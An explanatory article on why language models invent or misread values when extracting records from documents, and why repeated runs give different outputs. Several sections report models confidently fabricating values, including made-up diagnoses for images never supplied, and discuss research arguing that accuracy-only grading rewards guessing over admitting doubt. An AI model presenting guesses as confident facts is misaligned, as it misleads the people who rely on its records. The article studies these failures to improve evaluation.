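# Hallucination and nondeterminism when language models extract records from documents

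## How models turn documents into records, and what counts as an error

Document extraction means filling the named fields of a structured record with values found in a document. A hospital may want the diagnosis date and drug doses from a discharge letter, and an accounts department may want the supplier, tax and total from an invoice. Many organisations now use large language models for this, which write text piece by piece and can handle layouts that nobody described to them in advance. Two failures limit how reliable the results are. A model may return a value that the document does not support, called a hallucination, and the wrong value looks just like a right one. It may also return different values when it processes the same page twice, which is called nondeterminism.

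### From page image to record

To a computer, a scanned invoice from a German supplier is a grid of coloured dots with no text in it. The accounts department sets out the information it wants in a schema, a fixed list of named fields with the type of value each allows. The fields might include "invoice number" (text), "total" (a number) and "due date" (a date, or nothing if the page gives none). Schemas in the *ExtractBench* test set (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for the annual and quarterly reports of American companies.

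The older method of extracting records from documents has two stages. Optical character recognition (OCR) software first turns the page image into text. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, describes a version in which the OCR engine keeps the white space between words, so that columns remain roughly visible in the plain text. A program then combines the instructions, schema and text into a prompt, and the language model writes the record in JSON, a format that pairs names with values.

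The newer route skips OCR and gives the page image directly to a vision-language model. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) explains that a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, which the language model processes together with the prompt. On either route, the model can fill the whole schema in one pass. Some earlier tests asked a separate question for each field, a method that Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) reject in *UNIKIE-BENCH* because it ignores how the fields relate to one another. Ordinary software then reads the model's JSON output, converts dates and amounts to a standard form, and stores the record.

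When a language model works from OCR text, OCR mistakes pass straight into the record because the model has no access to the page image. Flattening a form into lines of text also removes the cues that tie a label to the box beside it, a problem that *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) observed on scanned forms. On receipts, the same study found that OCR garbled dates and amounts while the model still picked out the right field. A vision-language model keeps the layout but has to recognise the characters itself, and it can misread them.

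Shen and colleagues compared the routes on SAP's own supply-chain and finance documents, scoring each model by F1, a measure that combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of expected values found. With OCR text alone, most models scored between 66 and 74 out of 100. With images alone, scores ranged much more widely, from 50 for Claude 3 Opus to 77 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best result on any input before the team refined its prompt. Models given images misread more characters but were less likely to confuse which value belonged to which field. The models are now old and SAP's OCR engine is strong, so the scores matter less than the pattern of errors.

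Giving the model page images directly has a clearer advantage on handwriting. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini either page images of handwritten memory tests and attention-deficit questionnaires or the text that the OCR engine Tesseract produced from them. On the memory tests, the model was far more accurate with images, and it got 97.5% of the scores right on one of them, the Mini-Mental State Examination. However, Tesseract reads handwriting poorly, and a better OCR engine would probably have narrowed the gap.

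By late 2026, some systems were going over each page repeatedly. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can open a file, crop and straighten images, and run programs to check their own output. The agent that extracted the most documents without error cost about 41 cents a page.

### How the model picks each value

A language model writes a record one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, and the procedure doesn't require that token to appear in the document.

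The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent, but it can also make an error more frequent. Suppose an invoice shows a smudged tax amount of 2.32, and the model gives the first digit a 0.6 probability of being "4" and a 0.4 probability of being "2". The software writes the wrong digit in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and in 69% at 0.5. At zero it always takes the most probable token, so every run should produce 4.32.

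Providers can also force the output to fit the schema. OpenAI promises in *Structured Outputs* that the model will include every required field name and, where the schema lists permitted values, choose only from those. Tools for openly available models do the same by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema, as the developer Willison explains in the blog post *OpenAI*. These methods control only the form of the output, so a number field can contain 4.32 when the correct value is 2.32. In one of the five domains that Ferguson and colleagues tested, 90% of outputs were valid JSON that fitted the schema, but the pass rate against human-annotated values was 12.5%.

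A good schema also lets the model abstain by stating explicitly that a value is absent, illegible or uncertain. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues for keeping these states separate and never reducing them to an empty string. A doctor who sees an empty allergy field can't tell whether the discharge letter lists no allergies, the scanner cut off the line, or the model skipped it.

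### Kinds of error

The table gives an example of each kind. Ji and colleagues found the invented address, the misread tax and the misplaced total in the output of vision-language models. The example of lost brackets comes from *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a test of financial page reading. The remaining rows are constructed examples.

| Kind of error | On the page | In the record |
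|---|---|---|
| Invented value | No such address anywhere | A plausible address |
| Misread character | Tax of 2.32 | Tax of 4.32 |
| Right value, wrong field or column | A net total | The same figure as the gross amount |
| Wrong person or period | The father's heart attack, under family history | A heart attack in the patient's own history |
| Lost sign or unit | (1,200), accountants' notation for minus 1,200 | 1,200 |
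| Omission | A penicillin allergy on the second page | An empty allergy field |
| Inference presented as a transcription | An invoice date and "payment within 30 days" | A due date, marked as copied from the page |

Studies disagree about which of these errors to call hallucination. Ferguson and colleagues use the word only for a value returned where the correct answer is "nothing". *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) also limits it to material names and values absent from the article, and has separate classes for numbers that measure a different property and for values swapped between two materials. Two published hallucination rates may therefore be based on quite different kinds of error.

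Searching the page for each extracted value can catch an invented value but will miss a misplaced one. Ji and colleagues ran such a search, treating a value as faithful if it occurred anywhere in the page's OCR text. Models with similar faithfulness rates still differed substantially in F1. A net total in the gross field passes this test. So does a column of figures shifted by one row, since the numbers are all still on the page even though each is now beside the wrong label. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include this error in the list they compiled for *ParseBench-2*.

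Omissions attract less attention than invented values but can be just as common. In ultrasound reports on endometriosis, *Who Fails Where?* (2026) found that a small open model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right. Most of the errors were omissions and values that did not fit the schema, such as a measurement in several dimensions that the model had not split up properly. The human extractor made a similar mistake, reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it into the three fields the database required.

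Inferred values are the hardest to judge because they are often true. An invoice's due date may well be thirty days after the invoice date, even if the page doesn't state it. Lonkar does not count a plausible value inferred from context as a successful transcription. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports the same problem in extraction from an interview transcript, where the model added connections that the speaker had never stated, though some were reasonable. The remedy is to label inferred values as inferred, which keeps the useful ones without presenting them as evidence.

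How much an error matters depends on how the field is used as well as its name. Lonkar gives the example of a wrong date, which does modest harm in a search index and serious harm when it sets a filing deadline. A critical field is one where an error can cause serious harm or loss, typically a dose, an amount or an identifier.

### The text as written and its normalised form

A German invoice shows its total as "1.250,00 EUR", but the accounts system needs the number 1250.00 and, in another field, the currency code EUR. Lonkar recommends storing the text as written, its normalised form, and the rule that converts one into the other.

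Storing both the original text and the converted number makes it possible to tell two errors apart. If the page shows "1.250,00 EUR" and the stored text is "1.280,00 EUR", the model misread a digit. If the stored text is right but the number is 1.25, the conversion applied the wrong national convention. The risk of this second error is greater when the page omits the cents, because "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany and one and a quarter in the United States. For this reason, Doulcet and colleagues count swapped separators in a table as a critical error.

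Converting values to a standard format also keeps harmless differences out of the error count. He and colleagues point out that "$1.2B" and "1,200 million" can express the same amount. "16,950" and "16.950" differ by only one character, but on an American page the first is a thousand times the second. A comparison of raw strings would rate the first pair as very different and the second as nearly identical. Conversion can also hide a doubtful reading. If the scan shows "1.2?0,00" and the stored number is 1250.00, the record no longer shows that a digit was in doubt.

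### Accuracy and repeatability

Accuracy is the share of fields whose value is correct. Repeatability is the share of fields whose value stays the same when the system processes the document again. The table shows five runs on the smudged tax amount, whose true value is 2.32.

| | Same value every time | Value changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 2.32, 2.32, 2.32, 2.32, 2.32 | 2.32, 2.32, 4.32, 2.32, 2.32 |
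| Mostly wrong | 4.32, 4.32, 4.32, 4.32, 4.32 | 4.32, 2.82, 4.32, 2.32, 7.32 |

Errors in the bottom-left cell cause the most trouble, because a second run repeats them and makes them look correct. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) gives some idea of how often this can happen. Seven models extracted measurements and experimental conditions from 18 articles on calcium binding in heart muscle, five times each, and their answers were scored against an expert's reference data. The models got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs, 4.4% wrong in all five, and the remaining 19.2% right in some runs and wrong in others. Among the values whose correctness never changed, about one in eighteen was wrong. Some of these may have been wrong in a different way each time, which comparing runs would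 reveal, but the published figures don't separate them from values that were wrong in the same way each time.

Instability also makes a single test of accuracy unreliable. One of the seven models, Kimi K2.6, scored 95.2% in one run and between 78% and 81% in the other four. Romanov and colleagues used the models' ordinary browser versions, where the user cannot set the temperature, so part of the variation, though not all of it, may come from settings that a company could control. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extraction from court judgments, notes that identical requests can give different outputs even at zero temperature and with a fixed random seed. Two runs of its model agreed on the legal issues in 50 judgments with an F1 of 78.3%, while two human experts agreed with an F1 of 88.1%. Deciding what counts as a legal issue takes more judgement than copying an invoice total,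 so a simple form should give steadier results.

### The arithmetic of scale

Even with 99% accuracy per field, many records can contain errors. If errors are independent, a record of *n* fields is entirely correct with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. For 40 fields, that probability is about 67%, so about one record in three contains an error. For the 369-field schema in *ExtractBench*, it is about 2.5%. To get 99% of 40-field records entirely correct, the system could get only about one field in 4,000 wrong.

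At 99% field accuracy, a million 40-field records contain 400,000 wrong fields out of 40 million. That total is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but the number of faulty records depends on how the errors are spread. With at most one error per record, 400,000 records would be faulty and 60% would be clean. If the errors filled whole records, 10,000 records would be wrong in every field and 99% would be clean.

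In practice, errors cluster because one cause can affect many fields. A crooked scan affects everything on the page. Hsu and colleagues' system first sorts each page by form type, and they count every field on a wrongly sorted page as an error. Zhang and colleagues show how many fields a single oversight would make wrong in their test documents. In an investment filing, overlooking the note that a later amendment replaces the earlier tables would affect 308 of 3,986 fields. In a broadcasting report, missing the cap on one row would affect 21 of 35.

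Their results also show errors clustering in a few documents. On 20 documents built around diagrams, averaging about 117 values each, the agent running Claude Opus 5.5 had an average F1 of 98.2%. If that were the accuracy per field and errors were independent, two or three of the 20 documents would be perfect. The agent got 18 perfect. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells a competing extraction product. They created the documents artificially and tuned them to be difficult, so the error rates will not carry over to ordinary invoices, though the clustering probably will.

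The same error can also recur across records. If the conversion step mishandles a German supplier's decimal comma, it can do so on every invoice from that supplier. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier, or pages from one bank statement, as independent observations, because a check of a thousand fields from a handful of suppliers is weaker evidence about the rest of the archive than its size suggests.

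## Why models return confident wrong values

In training, a model learns which values usually appear in which kind of document, and it uses these patterns to fill in print that is hard to read. This usually makes the record more accurate, but it is also one cause of recurring errors. When the true value is unusual, the model can replace it with a more typical one, and nothing in the output shows the replacement.

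### How expectation can override the page

Suppose a discharge letter gives a dose of 7 mg, and a fold in the paper runs through the digit. The probability the model assigns to each digit depends on both that patch of the image and the surrounding text, such as the drug's name and the word "daily". Because training rewards good predictions, a well-trained model's probabilities should be close to those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, even though no part of the model works through the formula.

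The calculation needs two ratios. One is the learned expectation: for this drug, 5 mg is 20 times as common as 7 mg. The other is the visual evidence: a smudge of this shape is three times as likely to come from a 7 as from a 5. Multiplying them gives the odds of 5 mg against 7 mg:

20/1 × 1/3 = 20/3

Odds of 20 to 3 are a probability of 20/23, or about 87%. The model therefore returns "5 mg" with 87% confidence, and does so on every run at temperature zero, even though the image alone favours 7 mg by 3 to 1.

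Returning "5 mg" for the smudged dose is a reasonable bet. If an archive has 2,000 letters that give a dose of 5 mg and 100 that give 7 mg, and this smudge appears on 1% of the fives and 3% of the sevens, then 20 fives and 3 sevens are smudged. Returning "5 mg" for all 23 is right 20 times, which is the expected 87%. However, every smudged 7 is wrong, so all three errors fall on patients with the unusual dose.

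The 87% confidence is also accurate only if the documents resemble the training data. In a specialist clinic that prescribes the two doses equally often, the true odds are 3 to 1 in favour of 7 mg. The model still returns "5 mg" with 87% confidence, but is right only a quarter of the time.

A language model can misread a clean scan because it never receives the pixels themselves. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) points to the small layers that connect the vision encoder to the language model, which can discard fine detail such as the shape of small characters. Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 against a dose of 7 mg, but the shape on the page is 1,000 times as likely to come from a 7. With all of that evidence, the odds would be 50 to 1 for 7 mg, and the model would return the right dose with 98% confidence. If detail is lost, the 1,000 to 1 ratio may shrink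 to something like 3 to 1, even when a person could easily read the digit.

Traditional OCR engines tend to fail more visibly than vision-language models. They rely mainly on the shapes of characters, so damaged print often comes out as garble such as "wanfarin 7 rng", which a clerk or a spell-checker would notice. A vision-language model is more likely to write "warfarin 5 mg". The contrast is weaker for numbers, because an OCR engine that misreads a 7 as a 1 still returns a valid number. But OCR mistakes follow the shapes of the digits, so they sometimes produce an absurd dose. A language model's mistakes lean towards common doses, so a check for unusual values is less likely to catch them.

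### Hallucinations behind a low error rate

A human-rights archive in Uruguay provides real examples. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) compares 17 openly available systems on 175 pages from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of more than three million pages. Most pages are typewritten reports that government agencies produced during the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. The systems were four traditional OCR engines, ten vision-language models built for reading documents, and three general-purpose vision-language models. The archive is sensitive, so the team used only models that run locally, which excluded the leading commercial ones.

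The main measure was the character error rate (CER), which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate is the same measure for whole words. The table gives five of the results.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
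| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Gemma 4 | General vision-language model | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

On a typical page, Qwen made fewer than a third as many character errors as DocTR, the best of the traditional engines. But its mean character error rate (CER) was slightly worse than DocTR's because it failed badly on a few pages. Several vision-language models skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same tokens endlessly, often where the page had long rows of dots. These failures raise the CER, so an ordinary test will reveal them.

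Replacing a correct value with a plausible wrong one barely changes the character error rate (CER). On a page of 2,000 characters, a CER of 1.72% corresponds to about 34 wrong characters. Replacing a seven-letter surname with a different one adds at most 0.35 percentage points, and changing "7 mg" to "5 mg" adds 0.05. A page with 34 misplaced commas and accents gets about the same score as a page with five wrong names.

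Gardella and colleagues read through the output as well as scoring it. They had told every system that accepted free-form instructions not to correct spelling or invent text, and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. Most of the vision-language models still wrote plausible words for a region with no recoverable text. Different models wrote different words there, which suggests that the words came from learned expectations. Surya often resolved ambiguous Spanish words into English ones. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page, and elsewhere they replaced one person or country with another. Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for *abejas*, bees) but left "permamentes" alone, so a historian could not assume that it had changed the spelling consistently.

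Most of the substitutions occurred in clearly legible text, which the smudged-digit explanation does not easily account for. Detail lost between the page and the language model might explain a wrong digit or letter, but it less easily explains how one person's name becomes another's. Gardella and colleagues think the model departs from the source as it writes. If so, its predictions about likely text sometimes outweigh even good visual evidence. They give examples of these errors but do not count them, so the study provides no hallucination rate. Clean modern invoices would presumably produce fewer such errors.

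### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A wrong value such as "5 mg" would do much less harm if the model also marked the digit as doubtful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at OpenAI, argues that both training and grading discourage models from expressing such doubt.

Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound:

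error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ invalid statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model would be wrong if its probabilities were used to tell valid statements from random errors in an equal mix of the two. The last term, δ, measures how far those probabilities are from being calibrated at one cut-off, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The ratio of valid to invalid statements is usually small too, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right.

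Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Birthdays are the paper's main example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all of that text is true.

An extraction model doesn't have to remember a patient's dose, because the letter states it. If the digit is illegible, however, the dose is almost as arbitrary as a birthday, and an invoice number is even more arbitrary. The paper also covers errors about information in the prompt. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models handle text as tokens, which makes single letters hard to count, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them reliably. A vision encoder that blurs small print creates a similar problem, and agents that crop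 and enlarge parts of a page may overcome it much as spelling out the word does.

Later stages of training could teach a model to express uncertainty, but developers compare models by test scores. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong. Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining.

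They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points, and 0.9 means 9 points. For the smudged dose, where *p* is 0.87, answering gains about 0.48 points on average at the 0.75 threshold and loses about 0.30 at the 0.9 threshold. Setting *t* to zero gives ordinary grading, where a guess never scores lower than abstaining.

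*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, using an experiment on 4,326 short factual questions. Models answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. The version that abstains therefore scores ten points lower on accuracy. If each error also loses a point, it scores higher, averaging 0.52 per question against 0.43. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same reversal. An insurer that picks a model by the share of fields it gets right, and counts every abstention as an error, risks choosing a model that guesses when it should abstain.

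The main objection is that a penalty helps only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 95% confident but right half the time will still answer at a confidence threshold of 90%. The same experiment supports this objection. When the prompt described the scoring rule, all four models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero without the double-checking step, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

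The result doesn't refute the wider argument about incentives, because the experiment changed only the prompt after developers had trained and selected the models under ordinary grading. A proper test would require training a model with the penalties in place and checking whether its confidence better matched its accuracy.

Results on reading text in images are similar. Yao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. A right answer earned up to one point, a wrong answer lost up to one, and an abstention scored zero. The model averaged −0.164 on a broad test of text recognition and document questions, again worse than never answering. Discarding answers with low token probabilities raised its score to 0.108. The probabilities therefore held some information about the model's errors that the instruction did not bring out, though turning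 them into a reliable confidence score takes more work.

There are other explanations besides grading. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof has little bearing on copying an invoice number, and Kalai and colleagues answer that a model can always avoid a false statement by abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a more serious alternative. It says that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so training on their choices rewards a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. If so, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

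### Contradictory and scattered text

A file may be misleading even when every page is legible. Doctors often copy the previous day's note and edit it, so old information can remain long after it stops being true. Suppose four successive notes give a dose of 5 mg because each repeats the one before, and a fifth records an increase to 7 mg. The first four notes amount to one observation, and the fifth overrides it. But if a model treated each note as independent evidence favouring its own dose by 3 to 1, the first four would give odds of 81 to 1 for 5 mg. The fifth would reduce the odds only to 27 to 1, or 96% confidence in the old dose.

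Both doses are in the file, so a search for the returned value would find it and flag no error. A schema with a single dose field makes the problem worse, since the model has nowhere to record the conflict.

Long documents can cause errors when a value is far from the text that explains it. A cancer patient's diagnosis date may be in a pathology report on page 41, while a referral letter on page 2 gives the date of the first appointment. An annual report may state "in thousands" once, above a table that continues for several pages. A model that misses the connection can still fill the field with a wrong value of the right type, and a file with 30 different dates contains 29 such values for the diagnosis date.

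### When the page is missing

Removing the image shows what a model answers from learned expectation alone, because it has no page to read. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a test of this kind using CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. After OpenAI deleted every image, its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

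OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking initially appeared more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the rule instead of abstaining. An extraction schema consists of such rules, so a required number field with no way to abstain puts the model in the same position.

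Independent tests found much higher rates. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to general scenes, without supplying the images. It measured how often they described visual details without expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all did so more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that testers commonly add to prompts, most models reached 90% to 100%. Different questions and prompts probably explain much of the gap between these figures and OpenAI's 9%, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another set of documents. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

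The invented details were often specific, including car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not supplied, 200 times for each of five image types. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it gave normal findings and refusals combined, and severe heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. If an upload fails unnoticed in a hospital, a model could add a serious illness to the record that no document mentions.

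A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the image either. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six standard tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. By exploiting patterns in the wording, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same test. In extraction, a model can similarly get a field right because its value is predictable. A model that entered "EUR" on every German invoice would nearly always be right without reading the currency, so its accuracy on that field is poor evidence of how well it reads less predictable ones, such as invoice numbers.

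Asadi and colleagues (*Mirage Probes*, 2026) suspect that the same mechanism also operates when an image is present. That would fit the substitutions on legible pages in the Uruguayan archive, although neither study establishes the link.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that completely stopped a model from answering questions about blank images, the simplest case, but also made it refuse some valid questions. The remaining failures came from real images of the right kind, but the wrong ones for the questions. In a hospital, for example, another patient's discharge letter might be scanned into the file. Ordinary software can detect a blank page before the model receives it, but the other patient's letter is legible and complete, and a model can copy every value from it correctly into the wrong person's record.

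## Why the same document gives different outputs, and how to control it

Even at temperature zero, a language model can return different records for the same page and prompt. The server computes each probability with rounded numbers, and the rounding errors depend on how busy the server is. These errors are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model writes.

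### From a rounding error to a different value

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.23 gives 1.234, which rounds back to 1.23, so adding 0.004 four times, one at a time, still leaves 1.23. If the computer first adds the four small numbers together, it gets 0.016, and adding that to 1.23 gives 1.246, which rounds to 1.25.

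On the invoice with the smudged tax amount, the true amount is 2.32. The model computes a score for each possible first digit and picks the digit with the highest score. Suppose the score for "2" is the sum of eight numbers, 1.23 followed by seven copies of 0.004, while the score for "4" is always 1.24.

| Server | How it adds the eight numbers | Score for "2" | Score for "4" | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
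| Busy | One processor core adds them in order | 1.23 | 1.24 | 4.32 |
| Quiet | Two cores add four each, then combine 1.23 and 0.016 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 2.32 |

The exact sum is 1.258, so "2" should win, but the busy server writes "4".

Load matters because servers group requests that arrive together into a batch. A large batch has enough work to give every core whole sums to compute, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores. Horace He set out this chain of causes in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Ordinary serving software lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server computes with it.

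The steps a model needs to produce text generally avoid additions whose order depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Such additions were a common earlier explanation for the differing outputs. He tested this explanation by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same outputs. But each customer controls only their own requests, so everyone else's traffic is effectively a random input.

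### How often outputs change

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

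Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are true. The 80 texts also differ much less in their data than in their wording, since a "place of birth" field would have had the same value in 992 runs.

Most tokens in an extracted record are not in doubt, and rounding has little effect on those. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, tracked token probabilities over 50 runs of each test, using four open models and four types of processor. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is:

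*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is its score minus the second's. If rounding adds 0.1 to *d*, a probability of 0.5 rises to about 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 rises by less than 0.001.

For a token to change between runs at temperature zero, the top two candidates must also have nearly equal probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that only about 1% of the probabilities they tracked moved by five percentage points or more. A digit may therefore change between runs if the model gives it a probability of 0.51 and the alternative 0.49. But if the model gives the wrong digit 0.6 and the right one 0.4, it will nearly always output the wrong one, so repeating the request will rarely expose the error.

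Small differences matter more when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, because one different word early on can change everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at NeurIPS) tested four models on the same mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero, using 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In one case where the outputs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

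At BF16 precision, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a mathematics test diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. On a harder test, that model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with less than 2 for the two models that did not reason first. The harder test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points.

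Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more in large ones. The studies used different models and numbers of GPUs, and together they give no reason to think any particular batch size is safe. More recently, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the server's load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

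### Settings and inputs that also vary

Many reasoning models do not let the user set the temperature. A post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. The software company Braintrust advises customers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only if they have set the reasoning effort to "none". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol offers "none", so if the same rule still holds, their users cannot set the temperature to zero.

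The restriction is easy to miss. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the routing service ignores any temperature sent to that model and processes the request as usual. A hospital could have "temperature: 0" in its code and documentation while the setting has no effect. Sampling tokens at a temperature of 1 adds far more variation than rounding does.

The prompt can also change unnoticed. For a long file, a program often searches for relevant passages first and gives the model only those. If two passages have the same search score, their order may vary between runs, which changes the prompt. In *LLM Output Drift*, an IBM study, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) attribute some of the variation in their earlier runs to retrieval order, but in a separate check they found that changing the order had no effect at temperature zero.

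Servers also save the calculations for text that many prompts share. If every prompt in a bulk extraction opens with the same instructions and schema, the server processes that opening for the first invoice and reuses the results for the rest. Reusing them can change how the additions are grouped, and therefore how the results are rounded.

### IBM's test on financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three tasks at two temperatures, with 16 runs per condition, for a total of 480. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three American banks, wrote database queries, and produced short client summaries in JSON. The table shows the percentage of identical outputs at temperature zero.

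| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3 | 100 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that consistency falls as models grow, and they recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of consistency. The paper's 95% confidence intervals allow a true rate as low as 81% for a score of 100%, and as high as 36% for a score of 12.5%. The gap between the smallest models and GPT-OSS-120B is still too wide to be chance.

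The design cannot show that size caused it, because every model comes from a different family. GPT-OSS-120B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives rounding many more chances to flip a token. Qwen ran on a local machine, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. Qwen's average response time on the annual-report questions rose from 2.8 to 14.4 seconds as the number of simultaneous requests went from 1 to 16. That suggests the requests were mostly waiting in a queue, so the batch size may barely have changed.

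Comparisons within model families don't consistently support the size explanation. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in token probabilities across four Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, though none was as large as IBM's biggest. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked models to list the rules in written instructions, where many of the rules were explicitly labelled, and measured the overlap between repeated lists from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.39 and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.77 on the same 18 prompts. However, Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than its 8-billion-parameter model, a difference small enough to be chance.

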